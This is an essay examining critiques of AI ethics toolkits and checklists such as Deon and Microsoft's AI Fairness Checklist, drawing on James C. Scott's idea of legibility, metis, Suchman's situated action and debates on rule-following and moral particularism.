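# Situated practice and standardised artifacts: what ethics toolkits and checklists leave out

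## Ethics toolkits and the argument against them

Ethics toolkits and checklists are documents and software meant to help people who build technology foresee the harm it could do and prevent some of it. Technology companies, universities, non-profit groups and government agencies publish them. Many concern artificial intelligence (AI), where the industry calls this kind of work responsible AI. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) describes a toolkit as a curated collection of tools and materials, a category that also includes first aid kits and travelling salesmen's cases. An AI ethics toolkit may contain code that computes error rates, worksheets, discussion cards or workshop instructions. Most of its users had no part in making it. A checklist lists items for a team to do, confirm or discuss at set points in its work, and some toolkits are little more than a checklist.

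Critics of ethics toolkits argue that doing ethics well depends on knowing a particular place, its people and its problems, and that anyone who writes one document for every place has to leave that knowledge out. They rarely complain that the advice is wrong.

### Two sample items

Emily Miller and Peter Bull of DrivenData, a data science company, created Deon, a checklist program. The Python Podcast.__init__'s *Of Checklists, Ethics, and Data with Emily Miller and Peter Bull* (2018) introduced it as a way to improve conversation about ethics within and between data teams. A data scientist types one command, and the program writes a file named ETHICS.md into the project folder. The file holds 21 questions under five headings, from data collection to deployment. Question D.2 in DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* is "Have we tested model results for fairness with respect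 to different affected groups". It gives one example in brackets, a check for disparate error rates.

Suppose a bank's model predicts who will repay a loan, and it turns down 5% of the reliable borrowers in one group and 15% of those in another. A team that had compared these disparate error rates would know about the gap and could answer yes to D.2. It would first have had to decide some things that the question leaves open, such as which groups count as affected, which kind of error hurts people most and how big a gap is too big. DrivenData acknowledges this in its documentation, which describes the items as prompts for discussion among "good-faith actors", too abstract to recommend a specific action, and encourages teams to delete what does not apply and to write checklists of their own. DrivenData also offers a badge, a small image that a team can add to its project's documentation.

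Item 1.1.a of Madaio and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist*, which came out of Microsoft, has no yes or no in it. The instruction is "Envision system and its role in society", and six headings follow:

- the system's purpose, including whether it should exist at all and, if so, whether it should use AI
- sensitive, premature, dual or adversarial uses, and whether to prohibit them
- the places and periods in which people will use it
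- the people who will adopt it, use it or feel its effects, and the demographic groups they belong to
- the benefits each of those groups can expect
- the regulations, standards and policies that apply

The item belongs to the first of six stages in a product's life. The authors suggest discussing it at points such as the meeting where a company decides whether to go ahead with a product. They add that teams should treat the whole list as a starting point to customise, and that completing it will not guarantee fairness.

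According to Microsoft's *Fairness and interpretability in AI*, the checklist project began after requests for a one-size-fits-all fairness tool. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed the checklist with 48 practitioners (people who build, manage, sell or govern technology as a job) from 12 technology companies. In the first round of workshops, participants stuck notes with suggested changes next to the draft items and put coloured dots on the items their teams would find especially easy or hard.

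Most AI ethics checklists available when Madaio and colleagues wrote had yes-or-no items like Deon's. In other fields, pilots and surgeons use checklists largely as memory aids, while structural engineers use them to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks. D.2 has the form of a memory aid, though DrivenData wants it to start a conversation. It is hard to see what item 1.1.a could do other than start a conversation.

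### From principles to tools

Forms for judging new technology are older than AI ethics. *Putting AI ethics to work* (Ayling and Chapman, 2021) traces the current tools back through the privacy impact assessments of the mid-1990s to the environmental impact statements that began with a United States law of 1969–70. Ayling and Chapman date the first phase of AI ethics, which produced statements of principle, to 2016–2019. Technical work on fairness and transparency came next, followed by practical tools, audits and standards.

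Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, counted 84 documents of AI principles or guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all of them. Issuers also often used the same word to mean different things. Some who called for transparency wanted companies to disclose their source code, while others wanted disclosure of a system's limitations, or simply of the fact that AI was in use.

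Practitioners found such documents hard to apply. An engineer who accepts that a system should be fair still does not know how to make it fair, and two teams can interpret the same principle in conflicting ways without noticing, as Madaio and colleagues point out. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers said they would like practical resources to help with ethical questions, and they urge the field to move from the "what" of AI ethics to the "how".

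By then companies and researchers were producing tools. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, found 226 of them, even after excluding purely conceptual work and high-level guidance. Only 36.3% showed any sign that the makers had checked whether the tool was usable or effective.

Use of toolkits has also grown. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. Many participants in the early studies had never heard of the toolkits that researchers showed them, but in studies since 2023 many were already using and adapting such tools. Yet more than 100 of the papers report that the available policies, processes and tools are too abstract for real projects or fit them badly, which is much the same complaint that people used to make about principles.

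### Who does ethics work, and what "situated" means

In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, ethics work usually began with an individual who cared about it and improvised. More recent studies describe specialised jobs, such as responsible AI engineer, AI ethics specialist and policy analyst. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) call staff assigned this work "ethics owners", because companies say that a person "owns" a project when they are responsible for it, often across several divisions.

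Much of the work still falls to people whose main job is something else. Data scientists and engineers test models, user researchers and designers bring in users' experiences, and product managers coordinate. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked 13 practitioners how they would adapt the Microsoft checklist, and the group included a policy adviser, a designer and a sales specialist. Most people in these roles have too little time for the work. More than 120 of the papers in Deng and colleagues' review mention that companies often put responsible AI behind other development work.

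In this literature, an artifact is something made, such as a form, a template or a program. A standardised artifact, such as Deon's default list, has fixed content and is intended for use in many places. A checklist that researchers at Spotify wrote to address bias in their own company's music recommendations is a local artifact.

Practice is what people do, and social scientists call it situated because it is shaped by its setting, including the people present, the materials available, past events and the team's constraints. Two hypothetical teams could both truthfully answer yes to D.2 after doing quite different work. The first builds a model for a hospital, where a nurse mentions that patients who speak little of the local language tend to have incomplete records, so the team compares error rates by language. The second works for a lender, where rules restrict the collection and use of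 demographic data. It cannot sort applicants by race, so it spends two weeks with its lawyers working out what it may test. Neither team could have learned how to do its work from the question.

### The argument

Wong, Madaio and Merrill took their title from *Seeing Like a State*, a book by the political scientist James C. Scott about how governments simplify what they govern. They claim that artifacts can make a practice legible to people in other settings, but can also abstract away from how it is carried out locally. A director with forty teams can read their answers to D.2 in a few minutes and see who has yet to reply, but the hospital's yes and the lender's yes look the same. In a related criticism, Hollanek argues in *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* (2024) that most toolkits embody a reductionist idea of ethics, which limits how much change they can bring about.

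The critics' points fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. Good ethical judgement draws on local knowledge that rules do not contain.
2. An artifact made to travel must drop much of that knowledge.
3. Its users often cannot put the knowledge back.
4. Organisations come to treat the completed artifact as the ethical work.

Therefore, formalising ethics loses something that matters.

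The nurse had local knowledge, which comes from working in one setting and which people may never have needed to put into words. Madaio and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that AI systems and the places where people use them shape each other, so some risks, and the right response to them, may become clear only to someone who studies the system in its setting. Someone can write the rule "consider who will be affected" years in advance without knowing what a team will find when it follows the rule.

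The second premise is that a text written for many readers has to leave out details that apply to only some of them. D.2 has to make sense to both the hospital and the lender, so it cannot include anything true only of the hospital. This is usually called decontextualisation, which means removing the details of the setting in which a practice worked so that others can use it elsewhere. Critics argue that better drafting could reduce this loss but never eliminate it, because it follows from the aim of writing for many settings.

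Contextualisation means putting the details back by adapting a general artifact to one team, one product and the people it affects. Toolkit makers often invite this but, as Madaio and colleagues observe, seldom explain how to do it or who should. They therefore presume a "skilled practitioner" who knows what to change, can change it, and has some incentive to do so as part of the job. Practitioners may lack any of these. Wong and colleagues call contextualisation quite a burden for users, since many toolkits seem to be aimed at technical staff who may have no training in it.

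The fourth premise is about managers, customers and regulators as much as users. A file of answers is easier to store, count and show to someone than a difficult conversation. Madaio and colleagues argue that yes-or-no items make a decision with many competing factors look like a simple matter of compliance. Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared that their own processes were turning into "check-the-box" exercises. If that happens, a team that argued for two weeks gets the same credit as one that ticked every box in ten minutes, so teams have less reason to argue next time.

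The argument needs all four premises. If every team could restore the missing local knowledge, leaving it out would do little more than add some hours of work. If managers took the completed form as a reminder and judged the work by other means, people could still do what the form leaves out. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Whether rules can contain practical judgement is a question for philosophy and social theory, and anyone can see what a toolkit omits by reading it. But to learn whether users make up for the omissions, or what their managers do with the results, a researcher has to ask them or watch them work.

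The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a company can lose something that matters and still gain more than it loses, for instance if its teams would not otherwise have thought about fairness. Wong and colleagues write that their critique is not a call to abandon toolkits.

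## Legibility: what Scott argued about states and simplification

James C. Scott (1936–2024), who taught political science and anthropology at Yale University, came to the subject of *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by asking why governments always seemed to be trying to settle nomads, herders, vagrants and runaway slaves, and why they seldom managed it. He came to see settlement as one of many ways officials make a population easier to find, count and tax. Others were permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, land surveys and cities laid out on a grid. Each replaced arrangements that only local people could follow with something a clerk in the capital could read, a result Scott called legibility.

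### The German forest

The book opens with a forest, which Scott uses as a parable for much of what follows. Villagers in eighteenth-century Europe used forests for much more than timber. They fed leaves to their animals, ate the fruit, made fences and bedding from branches, and used bark and roots for medicine and tanning. The ruler's treasury officials were mostly interested in how much money the wood would bring in each year, so they recorded the wood and not these other uses.

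Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters in Prussia and Saxony worked out how to estimate that figure properly. One of them, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, sent assistants walking side by side through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one colour for each size of tree. They put a matching nail into every tree they passed. Afterwards they subtracted the nails left over from the number they had started with to find how many trees of each size the plot held.

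To estimate how much wood a forest held, foresters combined tree counts with tables based on a *Normalbaum*, or standard tree. The tables gave the volume of wood to expect from a tree of a certain size and age under normal conditions. If a plot has 1,000 trees in a class for which the table gives 0.8 cubic metres each, it should yield about 800 cubic metres. Anyone who knows the price of timber can then estimate the plot's value without visiting it.

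So far the foresters had only described the forest, which was hard to do because trees of many species and ages grew in no particular order. They therefore began growing one that was more like the tables. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species (often to one) and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. Norway spruce and Scotch pine replaced mixed woodland that had been mostly broadleaf. The new forest was easy to inspect and fell, and a crew could tend it by following a few simple rules.

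It also made money. A generation of trees, which foresters call a rotation, could take 80 years from planting to felling. The first rotation did so well that few owners wanted the old mixed forest back, though presumably the peasants did, because they had lost their grazing and their medicines.

The trouble became plain after foresters planted the second rotation. The first spruces had been living off soil that the old forest had built up. DeLong (1999) recounts in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of Scott's book, that clearing the underbrush had reduced the variety of insects, mammals and birds, and that without animals or rotting wood the soil recovered few of its nutrients. Trees of one age and one species also knocked each other over in storms and gave pests an enormous supply of the same food. Scott cites a German forester's estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30% of its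 production over two or three generations. Germans began to speak of *Waldsterben*, the death of the forest. Foresters put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees. They also raised and brought in ant colonies, and got schoolchildren to look after them.

The tables may have been quite accurate about timber. The foresters went wrong in treating everything the tables left out as irrelevant to what they measured. Because trees grow slowly, the mistake took about a century to become clear.

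### One owner for each field

The land register is a more ordinary tool of government. Scott asks the reader to imagine a village where families have the right to farm particular plots, but only in the main growing season and with certain crops. Every seven years the village redistributes the plots according to family size and the number of adults fit to work. After the harvest, anyone may gather leftover grain or graze animals on the fields. The fruit on a tree may belong to one family, while anyone can take what falls.

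When a tax official asks who owns a field, the villagers know exactly who may do what there and when, but a cadastral map, which shows every plot and goes with a register of owners, requires a single name for each. The person named gets the tax bill. Unless the law makes separate provision, that person also gets a far stronger claim to the land than any the village recognised, and the family that used to graze its goats there in autumn has no proof of its right to show a court.

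Scott accepts that customary village rules could favour the powerful as much as any register did. He objects that the map records only the part of village life that matters for taxation, and that the state then governs as if the rest did not exist.

### Three claims that readers run together

Scott makes three claims about legibility, some much stronger than others, though cases like these can give the impression that he thinks legibility is bad.

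Scott's most modest claim is that governing requires simplification, since no ministry could work with a full description of every village. He regards this as unremarkable and often benign. One of his examples is the standardised figures that hospitals report to the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta, which helped staff there notice diseases such as AIDS. The essay *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) accordingly interprets the book as an attack on authoritarian planning, not on science or modernity.

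Scott also makes the bolder claim that simplification changes what it describes. The foresters drew up tables and then grew a forest to match. In the 1790s, France introduced a tax on doors and windows, because an inspector could count them from the street and they gave a fair idea of a house's size. Since their tax depended on this count, peasants built houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover its money by raising the rate, but according to Scott the damage to the health of country people lasted more than a century.

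The claim for which the book is famous concerns disaster. Scott argues that the worst state projects of the twentieth century needed four conditions together:

1. the administrative ordering of nature and society, by means of simplifications like those above
2. high modernism, which is Scott's name for an extreme confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific principles
3. an authoritarian state, willing and able to force its plans on people
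4. a weak civil society, meaning that people outside government cannot organise to resist

Scott argued that the administrative ordering of society makes large-scale redesign possible, high modernism makes people want it, an authoritarian state carries it through, and a weak civil society cannot stop it.

Tanzania is one of Scott's main cases. From 1973 to 1976, Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into planned villages. Nyerere's stated reasons were decent, since scattered people were hard to supply with schools, hospitals and clean water. But officials put houses beside all-weather roads, sometimes on poor soil, and so far from the fields that farmers could not guard their crops. Crowding helped spread cholera and livestock disease. In the passages that DeLong quotes, Scott adds that the damage would have been worse if the state had been stronger and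 the peasants less good at running away, smuggling and dragging their feet. This fits his theory, because the third and fourth conditions were only partly present.

Soviet collectivisation met all four more fully. High estimates put the deaths at around 10 million. Scott observes that Stalin could still have considered it a success because the collective farms, though bad at growing food, let the state decide what peasants planted and take much of the harvest.

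### What happens when workers follow all the rules

Scott argued that even the most thorough plan works only because people keep doing things it leaves out. His best-known evidence comes from labour disputes. In a work-to-rule action, employees stay at their posts but follow every regulation exactly and do nothing beyond their job descriptions, and production slows to a crawl. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the maker of construction machinery, workers went back to the procedures the company's engineers had specified. They knew this would slow production and lower quality, because over the years they had developed quicker methods of their own.

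Management could hardly punish anyone for obeying instructions. But the instructions described only part of the work, and the rest was shortcuts, favours and adjustments that no engineer had written down. Scott concludes that a formal order depends on informal practices that it does not recognise and could not create by itself. He calls the skill behind these practices metis.

A data science team could work to rule on question D.2 of the Deon checklist, which covers fairness across affected groups. The team would run the comparison only for groups that already had a column in the database, and could then truthfully answer "yes".

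Work-to-rule shows that written rules are not enough to keep a factory running, so a manager who sees only the rulebook will misjudge why it runs. It doesn't show that the rules do harm. A factory that threw away all its written procedures might stop just as fast, and companies write some rules to protect workers from machinery rather than to speed up production.

Scott's advice to planners follows from this. He asks them to start by assuming that they cannot foresee the consequences of what they do, and gives four rules:

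- Take small steps, and look at what has happened before taking the next one.
- Favour changes that are easy to undo.
- Plan on surprises, for instance by preparing land so that it can grow any of several crops.
- Plan on human inventiveness, on the assumption that people who join a project later will know enough to improve it.

Discussing cities, Scott notes that each concession to variety takes administrative time and money, so officials tend towards one solution for everyone even when they know better. DeLong, drawing on the urban critic Jane Jacobs, writes that a government can at best plan *for* diversity, by building a framework and letting others decide what goes in it.

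### Objections to the book

Scott's book is full of stories about experts' failures, and this has bothered reviewers. DeLong asks why Scott began with German forestry rather than with England, where a century or so earlier systematic experiment had taught farmers a great deal about crop rotation and how to keep soil fertile. The political scientist David Laitin complained in a 1999 review that Scott's evidence was selective and that he made little attempt to weigh contrary cases. Some also dispute whether the failures were failures. One commenter on a blog post about the book argued that Nyerere's villages, despite the hardship, are a main reason why Tanzania is a nation state today.

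Scott can answer part of this criticism. His subtitle limits the book to how *certain* schemes failed, and finding what disasters have in common requires studying disasters. He also explains what restrained high modernism in liberal democracies: a private sphere that the state could not legitimately enter, an economy too complex for it to run, and above all elected institutions through which people could resist. But a collection of disasters cannot show how often legibility turns out well, so the book offers little support for the claim that standardisation usually fails.

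Another critic, the political scientist Russell Hardin, agreed that collectivisation failed but disagreed about why. He argued that farmers had no incentive to work hard, and that it did not matter whether planners listened to local knowledge. The two explanations are compatible, and both are probably true, but they imply different remedies. If an ethics checklist produces poor answers because its users lack time and get no credit for good ones, rewriting it to allow for more local detail will not help much.

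A broader objection is that legibility has benefits. Local arrangements are often cruel or corrupt, and outsiders cannot correct abuses they cannot see. Scott himself supplies some of the best evidence for this. Before the metric system, French lords collected rent in grain by the bushel, and each could decide how big a bushel was. Scott cites an estimate that the bushel used for one important rent grew by about a third between 1674 and 1716, while the rent stayed the same on paper. Peasants who asked for uniform measures were asking the state to make their lords legible. Equal citizenship also depends on laws that apply the same way everywhere and on records of who is entitled to what.

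Scott responds that legibility increases what a government can do, for better or worse. In 1941 the statistics office in Amsterdam mapped where the city's Jews lived. The occupiers used such information for deportation, though in principle officials could have used the same map to deliver food. That seems right, but the book does not settle how to tell in advance whether a particular simplification's benefits will outweigh its harms. The political scientist Henry Farrell takes Scott to be saying that they often do. In *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* (2007), he sums up that part of the argument by saying that there is no point in idealising serf-like conditions just because they preserved local knowledge.

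Farrell gives the example of credit. Bank managers used to lend to people they knew, based on their character. Lenders now rely mostly on formal measures such as risk scores, so many people can borrow who could not before. But these decisions no longer draw on what the manager knew about a customer, some of which was useful. In October 2007, Farrell wrote that too much faith in such measures was arguably part of the reason for the crash in mortgage lending then under way.

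### Hayek, markets and the tomato

DeLong's main charge is that most of this had been said before. Friedrich Hayek, an economist of the Austrian school, argued from the 1930s onwards that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs exists only scattered among people on the spot. No central board could gather it all, or give those people the freedom and incentive to use it. DeLong, who is not a follower of Hayek and calls himself a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, says he felt déjà vu well before the middle of the book. The book's index has six references to Hayek and none to Ludwig von Mises, who made similar points in 1920. Hayek's directly relevant essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" does not appear.

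In *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Timothy B. Lee places Scott's book squarely within Hayek's tradition, while noting that Scott declines to endorse Hayek's policies. Levy (2010), in *Letters to the Editor*, identifies an earlier precursor in Adam Smith, who criticised policymakers ready to flatten society so that their plans would meet no resistance. Levy adds that the two men's concerns differed somewhat, since Smith had more sympathy for established privileged orders.

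Farrell concedes that Scott should have said more about Hayek, but argues that the two reach similar conclusions from different premises. Hayek blames state planning, while Scott blames a wider process in which people replace local knowledge with what they can codify and count. That process becomes dangerous when combined with a government's grand ambitions. The foresters were serving the timber market as well as the treasury. The abstract of *Markets and Metis*, a more recent comparison of the two writers, describes much the same disagreement. In its account, Hayek's critique leads to the conclusion that societies need prices, whereas Scott holds that capitalist markets simplify too, and in perverse ways.

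DeLong seems to be right about who first made the argument against central planning. For ethics toolkits, what matters is whether anyone other than a state can do what Scott describes, because most organisations that use them are companies.

In his introduction, Scott calls large-scale capitalism just as much an agent of uniformity and simplification as the state, with the difference that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". He suggests that global capitalism may now be the stronger force for uniformity, and that states sometimes protect local variety against it. He also discusses Frederick Taylor, an American engineer whose clients were private firms. Taylor wanted managers to collect everything that workmen knew about their trade and reduce it to rules and formulas.

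DeLong is unconvinced that standardisation driven by the market could have the same consequences as forced villagisation. One of Scott's examples is the tough, rather tasteless tomato that growers developed for machine picking. DeLong replies that people bought it because it was cheap, and that nobody forced them to. Farrell answers that any standard good enough for trade between strangers, whoever writes it, will leave out what people who know each other would know. His favourite example is an international vocabulary for the stages of decay in fish. Buyers who have never met the fisherman need this vocabulary, and most are better off for having it, but it remains a substitute for knowing him.

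DeLong is right that a shopper who can refuse a tomato is in a far better position than a farmer whom soldiers can force to move, and this is a reason to doubt that markets produce disasters like the one in Tanzania. But Farrell also has a point when he denies that market standards preserve local knowledge, and DeLong's comparison does not show otherwise.

### Which conditions a toolkit meets

A voluntary ethics toolkit, compared with Nyerere's villages on Scott's four conditions, comes out as follows.

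| Condition | Tanzania, 1973–76 | A voluntary ethics toolkit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative ordering | Officials regroup scattered farmers into planned villages | Partly met, if someone collects and compares the answers |
| High modernism | Officials act as though they alone have useful knowledge | Seldom met; DrivenData, for one, encourages teams to edit its list |
| Authoritarian state | The government can move people by force, though not very efficiently | Not met; the publisher has no power over users, and an employer has only some |
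| Weak civil society | Farmers can evade the plan but not vote it down | Partly met; staff, journalists and regulators can object, but people whom the product affects may never hear of the toolkit |

The employer is the hardest entry to judge. A company has powers over its employees that a liberal state lacks over its citizens. It can tell them what to work on all day and dismiss them if they refuse, and they do not elect the directors. But employees can leave, and a bad checklist forced on them wastes their time, which is less serious than losing a harvest. If a bank's model turns away reliable borrowers, the model causes the harm, and the checklist is at fault only for failing to prevent it.

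Toolkits do rather well by the standard of Scott's own advice. A team can adopt one for a single project and easily drop it. Microsoft's invitation to customise its fairness checklist comes close to following his advice to plan on human inventiveness. Nobody should expect a toolkit to damage a software company as collectivisation damaged the Soviet countryside, and toolkit critics who borrow from Scott don't need to suggest that it would.

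They need Scott's two claims about simplification. One is that a distant reader can only work with a reduced description, which supports the premise that an artifact made for use in many places must leave out much local knowledge. This claim applies readily to companies as well as governments, because it depends on the number of places to be covered. A central ethics team responsible for forty product teams has the same problem as Scott's city planners. Writing forty separate checklists would take far longer than writing one, and nobody could compare the results.

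Scott's claim that simplification remakes what it describes supports the premise that organisations come to treat the completed artifact as the ethical work, but it transfers less certainly to toolkits. The foresters had an old forest to cut down, whereas many companies had only one worried engineer improvising before the toolkit, or no practice at all, so the checklist had little or nothing to displace. Market discipline is also weaker than in DeLong's example. A shopper can taste a tomato, but a loan applicant cannot tell how carefully the bank's data scientists answered D.2, so a company will not lose customers for answering it badly.

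The effect of a simplification also depends on power. French peasants bricked up their windows because an inspector counted them to set a tax. A checklist can similarly change how a team works if a manager, a customer or a regulator counts the answers and something depends on the total. An ETHICS.md file that nobody outside the team opens puts no such pressure on anyone, however much it leaves out.

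## Practical knowledge: what local judgement contains that rules do not

The critics' first premise is that good ethical judgement draws on local knowledge that rules do not contain, and how much a toolkit can lose depends on this premise. Scott devotes a chapter to this local knowledge, which he calls metis.

### What a harbour pilot knows

When a large freighter approaches a major port, the captain usually hands it over to a local pilot, who brings it to its berth. The captain knows navigation, which is much the same on any open sea, while the pilot knows one harbour's tides, shifting sandbars, unmarked reefs and traffic, and how the wind behaves off each headland. Much of the pilot's knowledge would be useless in another port, but Scott points out that captains, harbourmasters and marine insurers all agree it should prevail in this one.

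In Greek, metis meant something like the cunning of Odysseus. Scott applies the word more broadly to the practical skill and acquired intelligence people use to respond to constantly changing surroundings. They need it most in situations that are similar but never quite the same. Firefighters learn rules of thumb, but they also have to know which to apply, in what order, and when to ignore the rules. Metis contrasts with techne, knowledge that people can state completely in rules and teach from a book, such as Pythagoras's theorem. Factory work can also require metis. One worker, whose job the company classed as unskilled, compared running its worn-out machines to driving a car that pulls to the right whenever you brake.

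Tacit knowledge, a term associated with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge that people have but cannot fully put into words. Much of metis is tacit, but the two ideas differ. A pilot's knowledge of where a reef lies is local, but the pilot could easily mark the reef on a chart. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is very hard to explain, but it isn't local, since someone who learns in one town can ride in another. Scott counts both as metis, which blurs a distinction that matters here because the critics' argument depends on knowledge that is both local and missing from the rules.

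Rules can also omit knowledge only because nobody has written it down yet. Scott retells a story from medical training about a physician around 1900 who was remarkably good at diagnosing early syphilis but could not say how he did it. After two colleagues had watched him examine patients for several weeks, the three of them realised that he was responding to a slight tremor of the eyes, which any doctor could then look for. A toolkit maker might reasonably hope to identify and write down what an experienced ethics reviewer notices in the same way.

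Practical wisdom, in Aristotle's sense, is the ability to deliberate well about how to live and act, and it includes caring about the right things. He distinguished it from cleverness, which is skill at reaching any goal, good or bad. Metis is closer to cleverness. Scott judges it by practical success, such as whether the ship arrived or whether Odysseus outwitted the Cyclops. By that test, a trafficker who knows at which hotels the staff will ask no questions also has metis. Acting well requires local knowledge, but having that knowledge does not make someone want to act well.

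People with metis notice when circumstances change, rather than repeating what they did before out of habit. Older captains among the Bugis, a seafaring people of Indonesia, can wake from a sound sleep below decks when the waves begin to strike the ship from a new direction. By contrast, a data scientist who compares error rates by sex and age on every project because the last project did is acting out of habit.

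### Suchman's photocopier

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied a modern version of the same problem at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. Her 1984 doctoral dissertation became a book in 1987, which she revised twenty years later (Duguid, 2013, *On rereading*). Xerox also issued the study as a report, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), which examined a large photocopier with a computerised "expert help system" that was supposed to guide people through a job.

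The designers had assumed that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out. If so, a machine programmed with the user's plan can treat each action as a step in it and give the next instruction. Suchman filmed people using the copier and analysed the recordings much as a linguist would analyse a conversation. The machine could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, and not their discussions of what an instruction meant. A person standing beside them would have seen that they were confused. Suchman concluded that the machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances was both a central resource for its designers and a fundamental limitation. The designers could write the instructions in advance because the machine responded to so little of what was going on, and for the same reason it could not detect when an instruction had gone wrong.

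Suchman opens her report by comparing two kinds of navigator. A European navigator plots a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the boat. He can point to the island at any moment, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman claims that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, however much it was planned. The European also has to respond to the sea, though his chart makes it easy to forget this when he later explains what he did.

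AI researchers were then trying to fix the problem by giving machines more background knowledge, writing a script for each everyday situation, such as eating in a restaurant or attending a birthday party. Suchman doubted that anyone could list all of this knowledge. She cites an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation and, next to it, what the speakers had understood each other to mean. Whenever he asked them to be clearer, they had to write more, and what they wrote needed explaining in turn. Eventually they told him the task was impossible. On her interpretation, the students were producing new explanations rather than copying out a list that already existed in the speakers' heads, and could have gone on indefinitely.

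Today's language models handle ordinary conversation well, so her doubts do not apply to machines in general. But the models learned from enormous numbers of examples, not from a completed list of rules, which tends to support her view of such lists.

Plans are still useful. Suchman compares a plan to a map. Mapmakers can leave out most of the detail because they expect travellers to look at the ground and work out how the map corresponds to it. Similarly, people use a plan as a resource while acting, but it does not determine what they do. A plan is vague because its author cannot foresee the circumstances, and the vagueness keeps it short enough to use.

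Comparing a checklist to a map helps the toolkit makers as much as their critics. Question D.2 of the Deon checklist, on fairness across affected groups, omits almost everything about the hospital or bank where someone will read it. It can still be useful to readers who pay attention to those local details, just as a map of the whole country is useful to travellers who also look at the ground.

### Why a longer rule does not help

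If DrivenData added rules to make D.2 complete, someone would still have to decide how the words of each new rule apply to a particular case. Suppose it added that a group is affected if the model's mistakes harm its members more than other people. A team at the hospital would then have to decide whether a two-week delay in treatment counts as harm. If DrivenData added a rule about delays, the team would have to decide whether a patient who could not read the appointment letter had suffered a delay or missed an appointment.

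In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant used "judgement" for the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. He argued that if people needed a second rule to tell them this, they would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end, so at some point they must judge without a rule. Kant thought people could improve this ability through practice but could not learn it as a set of instructions. He observed that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still make mistakes in applying them.

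In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to write out a series by adding two. The pupil does it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can point to the earlier examples, but they also fit a rule of adding two up to 1,000 and four after that. The pupil may misunderstand any further explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that because people do follow rules, they must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they do. They mostly agree about how to continue because they have had similar training and share a way of life.

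The regress argument shows that somebody has to use judgement to apply a rule, but not that the judgement must be local, which is what critics of toolkits need it to show. The argument applies to every rule, including "stop at a red light", and drivers who have never met agree on what that means. Whether the judgement must be local depends on the rule. A data scientist in any city can answer a checklist item that asks whether the team has recorded when it collected its data, but people need to know a good deal about the hospital before they can apply "affected" or "fairness" to it.

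### Do moral principles have exceptions that nobody can list?

Moral particularists deny that morality is best understood in terms of principles, while moral generalists defend principles. Aristotle is often named as a forerunner of particularism because he held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part and that judgement ultimately depends on perceiving the particular case. Jonathan Dancy has developed the most radical version. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, he calls moral principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

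Dancy's main argument is holism about reasons, the claim that a fact which counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its being funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the joke is also offensive, and may be a stronger reason than usual if the company has become too gloomy. Dancy concludes that nobody can work out what to do by looking up each feature of a case and adding the results.

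Data about race are similar. If a file records applicants' race, a bank has a reason to keep it away from the people who decide on loans. But the same fact is a reason to use the file when the bank wants to know whether its model treats racial groups differently.

Generalists have a good reply, which Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have developed at length. A reason can vary with its context in a regular way that a principle could describe. For example, the bank could write a rule that staff may use data about race to test a model but not to decide on an application. Kant, who defended moral principles, seems to have thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action only when the action is otherwise morally permissible. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that fit all the cases would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists respond that this depends on what goodness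 and rightness are, which holism does not settle.

Some reasons also seem to count the same way in every case. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. He also objects that Dancy's examples are not of ultimate reasons. One might say that nobody values funniness entirely for its own sake, so its importance unsurprisingly varies with whether people will enjoy the joke.

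McKeever and Ridge also argue that a person can become good at judging new cases only if those cases resemble old ones in some orderly way. If every case were unique, experience would not help with the next one. This applies directly to metis because the pilot relies on yesterday's tides to predict today's. Anyone who values experience must therefore accept that there are patterns to learn, and a rule is an attempt to write a pattern down.

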